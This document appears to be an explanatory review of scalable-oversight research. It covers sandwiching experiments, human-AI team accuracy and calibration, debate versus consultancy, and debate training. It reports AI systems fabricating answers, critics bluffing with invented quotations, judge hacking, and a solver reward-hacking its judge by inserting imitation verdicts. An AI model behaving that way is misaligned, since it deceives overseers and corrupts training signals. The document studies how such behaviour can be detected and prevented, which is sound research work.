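Participants working on QuALITY could check answers better, by asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then searching the text for it. Even when the model only paraphrased, its response often included a specific detail they could search for, such as a radium gun. This worked less well on matters of interpretation, such as a story's message, where participants noticed fabrications in the model's responses.

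Questioning the model about an exam fact gave participants no access to anything outside the model. They could look for contradictions between its answers, but that can't expose an error the model makes every time. Bowman and colleagues print an example in which the question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a well-known 1939 experiment. The participant used the true-or-false method, starting a new conversation for each option. The model denied that it was the laissez-faire style and named the democratic one instead. It then denied that it was the authoritarian style, again favouring leaders who involved their followers. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

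The experiment also measured whether people knew how reliable their answers were. Participants chose one of five confidence levels for each answer, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. The calibration error is the average gap, across these levels, between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. A person who gets exactly 80% of the answers marked "80%" right, and likewise at the other levels, has an error of zero.

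With the model's help, participants' calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY but doubled from 6 to 12 on MMLU. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% without the model, slightly below the actual accuracy of 57.2%, to 80% with it, above the actual 75.4%. Both groups became more accurate, but the MMLU participants became overconfident, while the QuALITY participants became better at judging their own accuracy. One plausible reason is that only the QuALITY participants could check the model's claims against a text.

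Voting did not remove the overconfidence. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. The voting rule caused some of this overconfidence, because it multiplied the participants' probabilities as if they had reached their answers independently. But all four had talked to the same model, which could have misled them in the same way.

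### Simplifications and the authors' caveats

The experiment relaxed the full design in two ways. First, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it or look inside it, so they produced a set of answers rather than a model that behaves well without them. Bowman and colleagues argue that a success would still be nearly as informative, since developers could later use good answers from such a process to train the model.

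The other relaxation was to use the existing answer keys instead of experts. This made the experiment much cheaper, and it works for multiple-choice questions. But because no experts supervised the same model, the experiment can't show how much better they would have done. The 90% for MMLU estimates how well experts would answer the questions themselves, not how well they could have answered them by supervising this model.

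*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a later study that again includes an expert. The non-expert is a user who has a goal but lacks the attention or software knowledge to specify it fully or to check the model's output. The expert takes no part in producing the output and afterwards judges how closely it matches what the user intended. This is closer to ordinary work with a model than an exam is, because the result can be partly right and the user has to discover some of the requirements along the way. The score also depends on how the expert interprets the user's intentions.

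Bowman and colleagues made a further compromise by showing participants the correct answer as soon as they submitted their own. The researchers wanted participants to try many ways of questioning the model and see which worked. In real oversight, nobody can tell the overseer whether a method is working, so the experiment removed one of the main difficulties that sandwiching is supposed to reproduce. The participants don't seem to have learned much from the feedback. Their average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their aided work, and three of the eight did not improve at all. That comparison could still miss a lesson learned in the first few questions, such as how far to trust the model's facts.

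The paper lists several other limits. Conversation reveals only what the model will say when asked, while other incentives, or tools for examining its internal workings, might reveal more. The model had in effect practised multiple-choice questions, which are common on the web, whereas oversight will matter most on tasks unlike those in training. Participants were also sometimes confident in wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their results did not justify relying on plain conversation to oversee more capable systems.

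### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The main result, that people with the model outscored both people alone and the model alone, has a simpler explanation than people catching the model's mistakes. A person might answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers on the rest. The combined score would then be higher than either score alone, even if the person never examined the model's claims critically.

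In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in transcripts that Bowman supplied from the 2022 experiment. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication that Bowman and colleagues ran with a stronger model, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference in either dataset.

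This fits the simple strategy, since people who know an answer don't need to ask. We would also expect it if participants questioned the model conscientiously and harder questions took longer. An average of 4.5 messages on correctly answered questions doesn't look much like asking once and accepting the reply. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simple strategy may explain some of the gain.

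A small calculation, meant purely as an illustration, shows how much it could explain. Suppose that a person knows a share *k* of the answers and picks one of the four options at random on the rest. Alone, this person scores

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

Now suppose that the same person defers to the model on every question they don't know, and that the model is right on a share *m* of those questions. The team scores

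*k* + (1 − *k*) · *m*

The unaided MMLU score of 57.2% gives *k* = 0.43. With *m* = 0.572, the model's own score, the second formula predicts 75.6% for the team, and the participants scored 75.4%.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers known (*k*) | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Predicted team score, model simply asked | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Predicted team score, model with best prompting | 80.4% | 77.3% |
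| Observed team score | 75.4% | 76.8% |

On QuALITY, the observed score is almost five points above the first prediction. The transcripts suggest that participants benefited from being able to check quotations, but with only 100 questions, a difference of five points could be chance. A participant who got answers as good as those from the best prompting could also have reached 77% just by accepting them.

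The close match on MMLU is partly luck too. The formula assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and on those they don't, but questions that are easy for people are probably easier for the model as well. If the model was right on 70% of the questions people knew, it would have needed only about 48% on the others to average 57.2%, and deference would have given a team score of about 70%. In that case, the participants contributed something beyond their own knowledge. Deference is therefore enough to produce the MMLU result, but the calculation doesn't establish that this is what happened.

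The distinction matters when the model improves. Under the simple strategy, the team's advantage over the model alone is *k*(1 − *m*), which comes to about 18 points on MMLU in the 2022 experiment. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the advantage shrinks to about 2 points. The person would still correct 43% of the model's remaining mistakes, but only because the questions have stayed the same. On questions so hard that people know almost none of the answers, *k* is close to zero and the team scores about the same as the model alone.

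### A repeat with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which prior knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that hardly anyone speaks. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, according to the published paper, though an earlier preprint names GPT-4 in some places. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly (75%).

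Participants gave their best guess, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They could not use the web. The instructions described the methods that had seemed to help in 2022, such as asking for individual facts, asking true-or-false questions, and clearing the conversation to look for contradictions.

Recchia and colleagues report that participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation, where guessing gives 50%, and 71% of the time afterwards. This was a large improvement, but 71% is significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer. The simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest would also have done better. With two options, an unaided score of 55% means that participants knew about a tenth of the answers, so this strategy would have scored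 about 77%.

Across the experiment, participants gave 192 answers to questions that the model had got wrong, and 72 of these answers were right. Tossing a coin would have given about 96 right answers. On the 576 answers where the model had been right, participants failed to give the correct answer about 100 times, including the times they remained undecided, which the researchers scored as wrong. Participants therefore lost somewhat more correct answers by departing from the model than they gained by correcting it.

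Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people ended up right despite the model's original error. In 20, the model gave the correct answer this time, so the participant didn't have to detect anything. A few others resulted from slips or prior knowledge. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, put together the right answer from several replies, or both. That is real oversight, but it affected only about one in five of the model's errors. It would also be less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceiving its overseer.

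Half the participants also received two short arguments written by a model, one for each answer, before the conversation. Considering the opposite case was meant to make people less ready to believe the first answer they heard. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and did better than the others when the model was wrong. Overall they scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the group without arguments scored significantly below the model's 75%.

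The researchers had not planned the analysis that found a benefit on questions where the model was wrong, so that result needs replicating. However, the probabilities people gave after seeing both arguments were less accurate overall than the other group's, probably because the other group trusted the model more firmly and the model was usually right. A protocol that makes people more sceptical will score worse on such a measure whenever the model is usually right. Debate extends the idea of showing people both arguments by letting the two sides answer each other.

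Offering £6 to participants whose questioning methods proved useful made no significant difference. The methods themselves mostly made no significant difference either. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations and told it to question itself in the same way on 72 new questions, of which it normally got 75% right. The most successful imitation reached 84.9%, just short of the ten-point gain that would have earned the bonus. The participant being imitated had held unusually long conversations, and the improvement may have come mostly from giving the model more opportunity to reconsider.

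### Research after seeing the model's answer

The participants in the 192-person experiment had about seven minutes per question and nothing to check the model's answers against. Recchia and colleagues removed both restrictions in a larger effort, for which they hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each freelancer answered 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For every question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer written by GPT-4 and gave their estimates again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using any AI, and gave their final judgement. The AI's answers were again correct 75% of the time, though the freelancers knew only that most of them were correct.

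A randomly chosen half of the freelancers also received a list of six points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, close enough to rule out a benefit of more than a percentage point or two. In the first of two waves, freelancers with the list scored 72% against 74% for the others, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and let people stop when they felt certain.

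The poor quality of the lists partly explains this. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, specialists judged that only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The figure was 55% for the points that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

More worryingly, the freelancers on average believed the AI's answer more strongly after 20 minutes of research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. They did move further towards right answers than towards wrong ones, so the research was of some use. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Several others reasoned that the AI was probably right because they had found nothing to contradict it.

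Two biases could produce this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes, and to discount the rest. Recchia and colleagues think that reading the AI's answer triggered confirmation bias in participants, who then became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's explanation.

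That is a reasonable reading, but some of the rise in confidence can be explained without bias. The participants knew that the AI was usually right, so it made sense to trust an answer a little more if they searched for an objection and found none. This would be a mistake only if their search had little chance of finding an objection, and it is hard for non-experts to judge that in a specialised field.

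For comparison, Recchia and colleagues added a group of ten people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, within a point of the others, so on average the AI's answers seem to have added nothing to what a patient web search could achieve. The ten people's scores varied much more, however. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of those who had seen the answers were much closer together and close to the AI's own 75%, as one would expect if most people mostly went along with it. A group of ten people who were not randomly assigned is too small to prove that an AI's answer holds back the best researchers, but any future study would benefit from including a large enough group of this kind.

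### When people and AI do better together

Research on human-AI teams outside AI safety had already given reasons to doubt that the 2022 result would hold generally. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 found that teams did worse, on average, than the better of their two members. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect in either direction. Teams tended to do worse than their better member when making decisions, which is what an overseer does, and better when creating something.

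The relative strength of the people and the AI mattered most. When the people were better, the team usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding people usually made the result worse. The oversight experiments largely follow this pattern. On MMLU, unaided people and the simply prompted model had the same score, so each could help the other, and the team did well. On the law, medicine and Lojban questions, people started at 55% and the model at 75%, and the team scored below the model. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people improved the AI's results on sentences where the AI was unsure and people were already more accurate.

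On QuALITY, the exception, the team comfortably beat the model, even though the model scored ten points higher than the unaided readers. The readers had the whole text on their screens, so they could save time by using the model's quotations without having to trust the model. If that explains the result, overseers may benefit more from material they can verify quickly than from conclusions and explanations. Earlier work discussed by Bowman and colleagues found that simple explanations from an AI generally made people trust it too much, and that teams did worse when the AI showed its answer before the person had tried the problem. *READY or Not* cites research showing that explanations by themselves are not enough for a human-AI team to do better than either member alone.

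This is awkward for sandwiching, which is meant to prepare for the case in which the AI is stronger than the human. It also makes the model's own answer the natural baseline. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as the standard comparison, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers and the judge may simply agree. In work published in March 2026, they stress that their own failures involved two simple protocols and are weak evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. But they also knew of no public test in which human judges overseeing a frontier model had done better with a protocol than with open consultancy. In the experiments where debate had beaten consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right only half the time.

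## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, a second AI wins by exposing the first one's errors, which a person questioning a single AI would have to notice alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the protocol in 2018 for judges who could not have found the answer themselves. Researchers have since tested debate with human and model judges. Their results depend heavily on how much the judge can see and on which alternative they compare debate with.

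### Why truth might have an advantage

Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate as a way to train models. Two systems practise against each other, as Go programs do, and one wins what the other loses. Suppose a debater claims that a forty-step calculation gives 612. The judge can't follow all forty steps, but if the opponent says step 17 contains an error, the judge has to check only that step. If the calculation is right, the opponent has no real error to point to. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the core premise as being that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, honest answers win more often, and training should make both systems more honest, even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

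A dishonest debater might build an argument so tangled that even an honest opponent can't say which step is wrong. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument and have designed variants of debate to reduce the risk. The judge may also have predictable weaknesses, such as favoring long or confident arguments, and debaters trained to win may learn to exploit them. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call this judge hacking. They argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of varied judges might help.

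Most experiments involve no training. They test whether a judge benefits from reading a debate between people or existing models, so they don't show what debaters would learn to do after thousands of rounds in front of the same judge.

### Debates about a hidden story

The first experiments with language tasks were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the accuracy of human judges.

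Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023, with longer debates and a judge who never saw the story. Julian Michael describes the design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge certified quotations from it. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single consultant argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can show the judge that evidence. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not show the same benefit, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet a skilled enough debater.

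A year later, models argued well enough for their debates to help judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the story from the judge and let two strong models argue about it. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of an argument and using the most convincing one, made the judges more accurate. This fits Irving and colleagues' premise that skill should help the honest side more.

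However, these gains may come simply from finding the right passage, which is mainly what a judge who hasn't read the story lacks. Each debater has a reason to look for the helpful passage, and the judge knows that the quotations are real. Once a debater quotes the right sentence, the judge may need only to read it, and a good search tool could have supplied the same sentence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. They take this as a sign that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

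That matters for scalable oversight because a superhuman system may reason better than its overseer as well as having read more. A doctor who has all of a patient's test results may still be unable to follow an AI's argument for an unusual diagnosis, and no quotation from those results will settle whether the argument is right. The hidden-story results still have some value, because quotations can be selective and the judge had to decide between two sides that could both quote.

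A 2024 study by Google DeepMind researchers, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when the judge and debaters were the same model.

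### What debate has to beat

Comparing debate with direct answering shows whether the judge learned anything from the debate, and comparing it with consultancy shows whether the second AI was needed. The consultant's instructions strongly affect the second comparison. In 2024, Fabien Roger argued for open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues adopted it because assigned consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would never have given.

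A made-up judge shows the size of the effect. Let *c* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, *t* the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and *f* the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. On questions with two options, the judge's accuracy is

*c* · *t* + (1 − *c*) · (1 − *f*)

Suppose that *t* is 90% and *f* is 60%, so the judge is rather gullible. With assigned consultancy, *c* is 50% and the judge scores 65%. With open consultancy, if the consultant chooses the right answer 90% of the time, the judge scores 85%. If the same judge scored 76% after a debate, that would be eleven points higher than with assigned consultancy but nine points lower than with open consultancy.

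Neither baseline is correct for every purpose. Open consultancy is closer to how people use an assistant now, so it is the better comparison for a developer who wants accurate answers from a mostly honest model. But its high score depends on the model's honesty. If a future model deliberately misled its overseer, *c* would fall, and the judge's gullibility would matter much more. Assigned consultancy at least measures that gullibility. The most informative experiments would report *t* and *f* separately.

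### People judging claims about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues published the newest test with human judges in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The study used judgements from 507 people recruited online. It hid no text from them, but they were not allowed to look anything up.

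One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it had only funded exploratory research and later abandoned it. The honest debater cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that the United States couldn't have banned something that didn't exist.

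Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever been developed. They then chose one of two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. In the consultancy condition, they exchanged messages with a single AI that argued for an assigned statement. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after |
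|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain in accuracy after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correcting for the number of tests), as was the gain for weighted voting. Consultancy, in which people talked to a single AI, did not improve their accuracy, but it raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than debate produced.

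However, the debate group started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It began below 50%, the level expected from guessing, and more than half of its gain only brought it up to that level. The difference in starting accuracy came mostly from people with a false general belief. These people initially chose the true statement only 20% of the time in the debate group, compared with 37.5% in the consultancy group, and they made up a larger share of the debate group.

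The way people changed their answers suggests that debate helped them find the right one, rather than only moving them back towards guessing. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. People who guessed again would abandon right and wrong answers at similar rates. That is roughly what happened in consultancy, where 16 of 39 people corrected an error and 18 of 41 gave up a right answer.

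The final accuracy of 57.6% is still modest, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the range includes 50%. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it in a chat room. They started at 52.0% and 50.5% and gained 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three debate groups, with more than 300 people in total, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. This rise is probably the best estimate of the effect, and the final accuracy is clearly better than guessing, but an overseer who is wrong on four questions in ten isn't reliable.

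Voting improved on this somewhat. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the votes reuse answers from the groups already described. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 65% of the time, so the vote did about as well as we would expect from combining independent answers. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after people talked the debate over with each other, while their confidence rose by about five points.

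A developer could also keep only the confident verdicts. In the combined data from debate and discussion, people who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. But the less confident cases, which may well be the hard ones, would then have no usable verdict.

The questions limit the study. They are hard because few people know the facts, and they don't require long chains of reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have specialists check them.

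### Model judges in place of people

Training with debate requires far more verdicts than people could give, so the judge will usually be a model. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that human judges did better than model judges in every protocol they tried. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to newer models, which often answered correctly before reading them.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
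|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). That model also lost about eight points after consultancy, so the assigned advocate may have harmed its accuracy as much as the debate did. Gemma's result is more troubling because it had a fair amount of relevant knowledge, yet scored slightly below chance after two stronger models debated.

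The paper's title contrasts people who correct themselves with models that don't, but before the debate the people were near 50% accuracy and most of the models were above 80%. To make the starting points more equal, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the model judges to hold a false general belief and half to hold a true one, which lowered average accuracy before the debate to around 50%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, gains about as large as people's. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51%, because the debate pushed each half of its judges slightly further towards the belief they had been given.

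These instructed beliefs may not be a good substitute for real ones. The prompt told the judge to respond from an assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave good reasons, so a judge that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges human-like personas in 2025 work on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those judges outperformed both people and models without a persona, whereas the judges with instructed beliefs in the newer study were about as accurate as people. It is therefore hard to predict from a model judge how people would respond to the same debate.

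Using several model judges did not reliably solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed five models and varied personas from 58.3% to 64.3%, though the experiment can't show whether the variety of models or of personas was responsible. These results fit the warning by Voudouris and colleagues that copies with a shared bias will not correct each other.

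Very weak judges may need a different protocol from debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested one in which two models work through their disagreements step by step and present a consensus. This protocol beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. A consensus is easier to follow than a debate, but it lacks debate's main protection, because two models that share an error, or are both acting to hide one, have no incentive to expose it.

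### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would predict whether debate helps. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which saw the whole problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend a view it didn't hold. They compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

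The judges were scored with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves every solution scores badly, even if most solutions are correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
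| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The gains on the first three pairings were significant, though the one for Qwen3.5-122B shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. On these pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions after debate than after consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning.

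The two groups differed in whether the critic had a "usable advantage". The critic had to be better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was after seeing only the solution, and the judge had to check the critic's objections against the problem. In the pairings that gained, judges did some checking themselves in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, tending instead to summarize what the two sides had claimed.

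A developer could measure both parts of this condition before relying on debate. But Elasky and colleagues are right to call it a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. Both parts also failed on the same two pairings, so we can't tell whether the failure of only one would be enough to spoil a debate.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. A judge who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with a judge who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Consultancy still did worse than debate on the code problems when a second consultant was added to use a similar amount of computing. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from one independent critique, which agrees with earlier findings that model-written critiques help people find flaws.

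In the pairings where debate raised the judge's score, that score ended within three points of the critic's own. If the critic is honest, as it seems to have been here, a developer could use its verdict directly, without a judge. The judge becomes valuable when the critic might lie, but this experiment gave the critic no reason to. Debate therefore passed a test of whether a weak judge can use a stronger model's honest criticism. It is harder for a judge to resist a dishonest critic, which training can produce.

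### Training with debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates about texts from QuALITY. Model judges answered more questions correctly after reading debates between the trained models. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, didn't improve the judges' accuracy, although the consultants also learned to persuade. The debaters were assigned answers to defend, so the experiment didn't show whether training would make a model choose to defend the correct one.

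In more recent experiments, the model writes its own solution, so researchers can measure whether the solutions improve. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics in front of a weaker judge. The share of correct solutions rose, but the judge got worse. The critic learned to attack solutions in harsh language whether or not they contained errors, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In one version, the critic first called the solution correct, then condemned it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

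The judge's decline matters even if the solver still improves. Developers want debate for tasks where nobody can check the solutions, and there the judge's verdicts would be the only sign of progress. If the judge kept rejecting good work or accepting bad work, developers could not tell whether the solver was improving.

Google DeepMind researchers got a more encouraging result on harder mathematics problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge alone supplies the reward. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver, a stronger Gemini model, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in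 its favour, and in debate a critic received the remainder. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. It began to insert comments that imitated the judge's verdict, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Reward kept rising while the solutions got worse, as in the earlier experiments on optimising against a reward model.

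With a critic, the judge remained able to tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on correct answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two. The gain is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. Without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is very useful.

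Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. A second experiment suggests that the arguments also matter. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, debate with a critic still did better than no critic, and a rebuttal from the solver improved results further.

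In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether the solution was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues, who think players will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them, capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. With the weakened judge, even a capped critic bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. A word limit that stops such tricks also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

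One of their side experiments bears on the premise that truth has the advantage. They used the correct answers to train a critic to judge solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing a weaker judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs to learn. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), researchers at Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that won. On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this drop. Favouring the most successful critiques brought no clear further benefit, so an ordinary critique seemed to be enough. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not train alongside the solver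 were no better than no critic. Arcadia's main results come from 28 questions and a method that can't teach a model new strategies. An untrained critic may be enough against a solver that isn't trying hard to deceive the judge, but may fall behind once the solver has learned how.

### Scoring the incentive for truth

When debate is used to train models, judge accuracy is an indirect measure of how well it works, because debaters learn from their reward. Sudhir and colleagues use a more direct measure, the agent score difference, which shows whether debaters get more reward for being honest. They argue that the results of earlier debate experiments can't be generalized to other protocols, and they provide software that scores any protocol in the same way, which they demonstrate on debate.

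In a debate between two assigned answers, the agent score difference contains the same information as accuracy. Whenever the judge doesn't choose the true answer, the false one wins, so the two probabilities in the formula add up to one. For a judge who is right with probability *a*, the score is

ln *a* − ln (1 − *a*)

This gives 0 for a judge who guesses at random, 0.31 for one who is right 57.6% of the time, and 1.15 for one who is right 76% of the time.

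This measure changes how debate compares with consultancy. The gullible judge in the earlier example accepted 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a score of ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or about 0.41. The score is the same whether the consultant is assigned an answer or chooses one, because it doesn't depend on how often the consultant is right. Open consultancy was more accurate than the imaginary debate, at 85% against 76%, but the debate rewarded honesty far more. A developer who trusts the model and wants good answers now would therefore prefer open consultancy, while one training a model whose honesty is in doubt would do better with debate because it gives the model a stronger incentive to be honest.

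The score can still mislead if researchers measure it only once. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic conceded frequently at the start of training and rarely by the end, so an early score would not have applied to the trained critic. If a protocol is meant for training, researchers need to measure the score again after the debaters have trained against the judge.

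## Experiments in which a weaker model trains a stronger one

Researchers use conversation, critique and debate to improve an overseer's verdicts. They also study how much a strong model can learn from verdicts that are still flawed. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels performs better than that supervisor, much as a pupil whose teacher marks some sums wrongly may still work out the rules of arithmetic. If this happened reliably, people could train a superhuman system even though they often misjudged its work.

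### A small model in place of people

Nobody can yet observe people supervising a system far more capable than they are, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed an analogy in which a small language model stands in for the people and a large one for the future system. Because the experiments need no human participants, they run quickly, and researchers can try any pair of models on any task that has an answer key.

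The large model might learn to reproduce the small model's answers, including the mistakes, because the training rewards matching them. But it might instead infer the task roughly from those answers and use its existing abilities to do it. A model that can write complicated code probably has some ability to tell whether code does what the user asked. The small model then only has to draw out that ability, rather than teach the large model something new.

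Each experiment takes three training runs. In the usual design, researchers split a set of questions with known answers into two halves and set aside other questions for testing.

1. They train the small model on the correct answers to the first half. Its test score is the weak score.
2. The small model answers the second half, and the researchers train the large model, called the student, on those answers. The student's test score is the weak-to-strong score.
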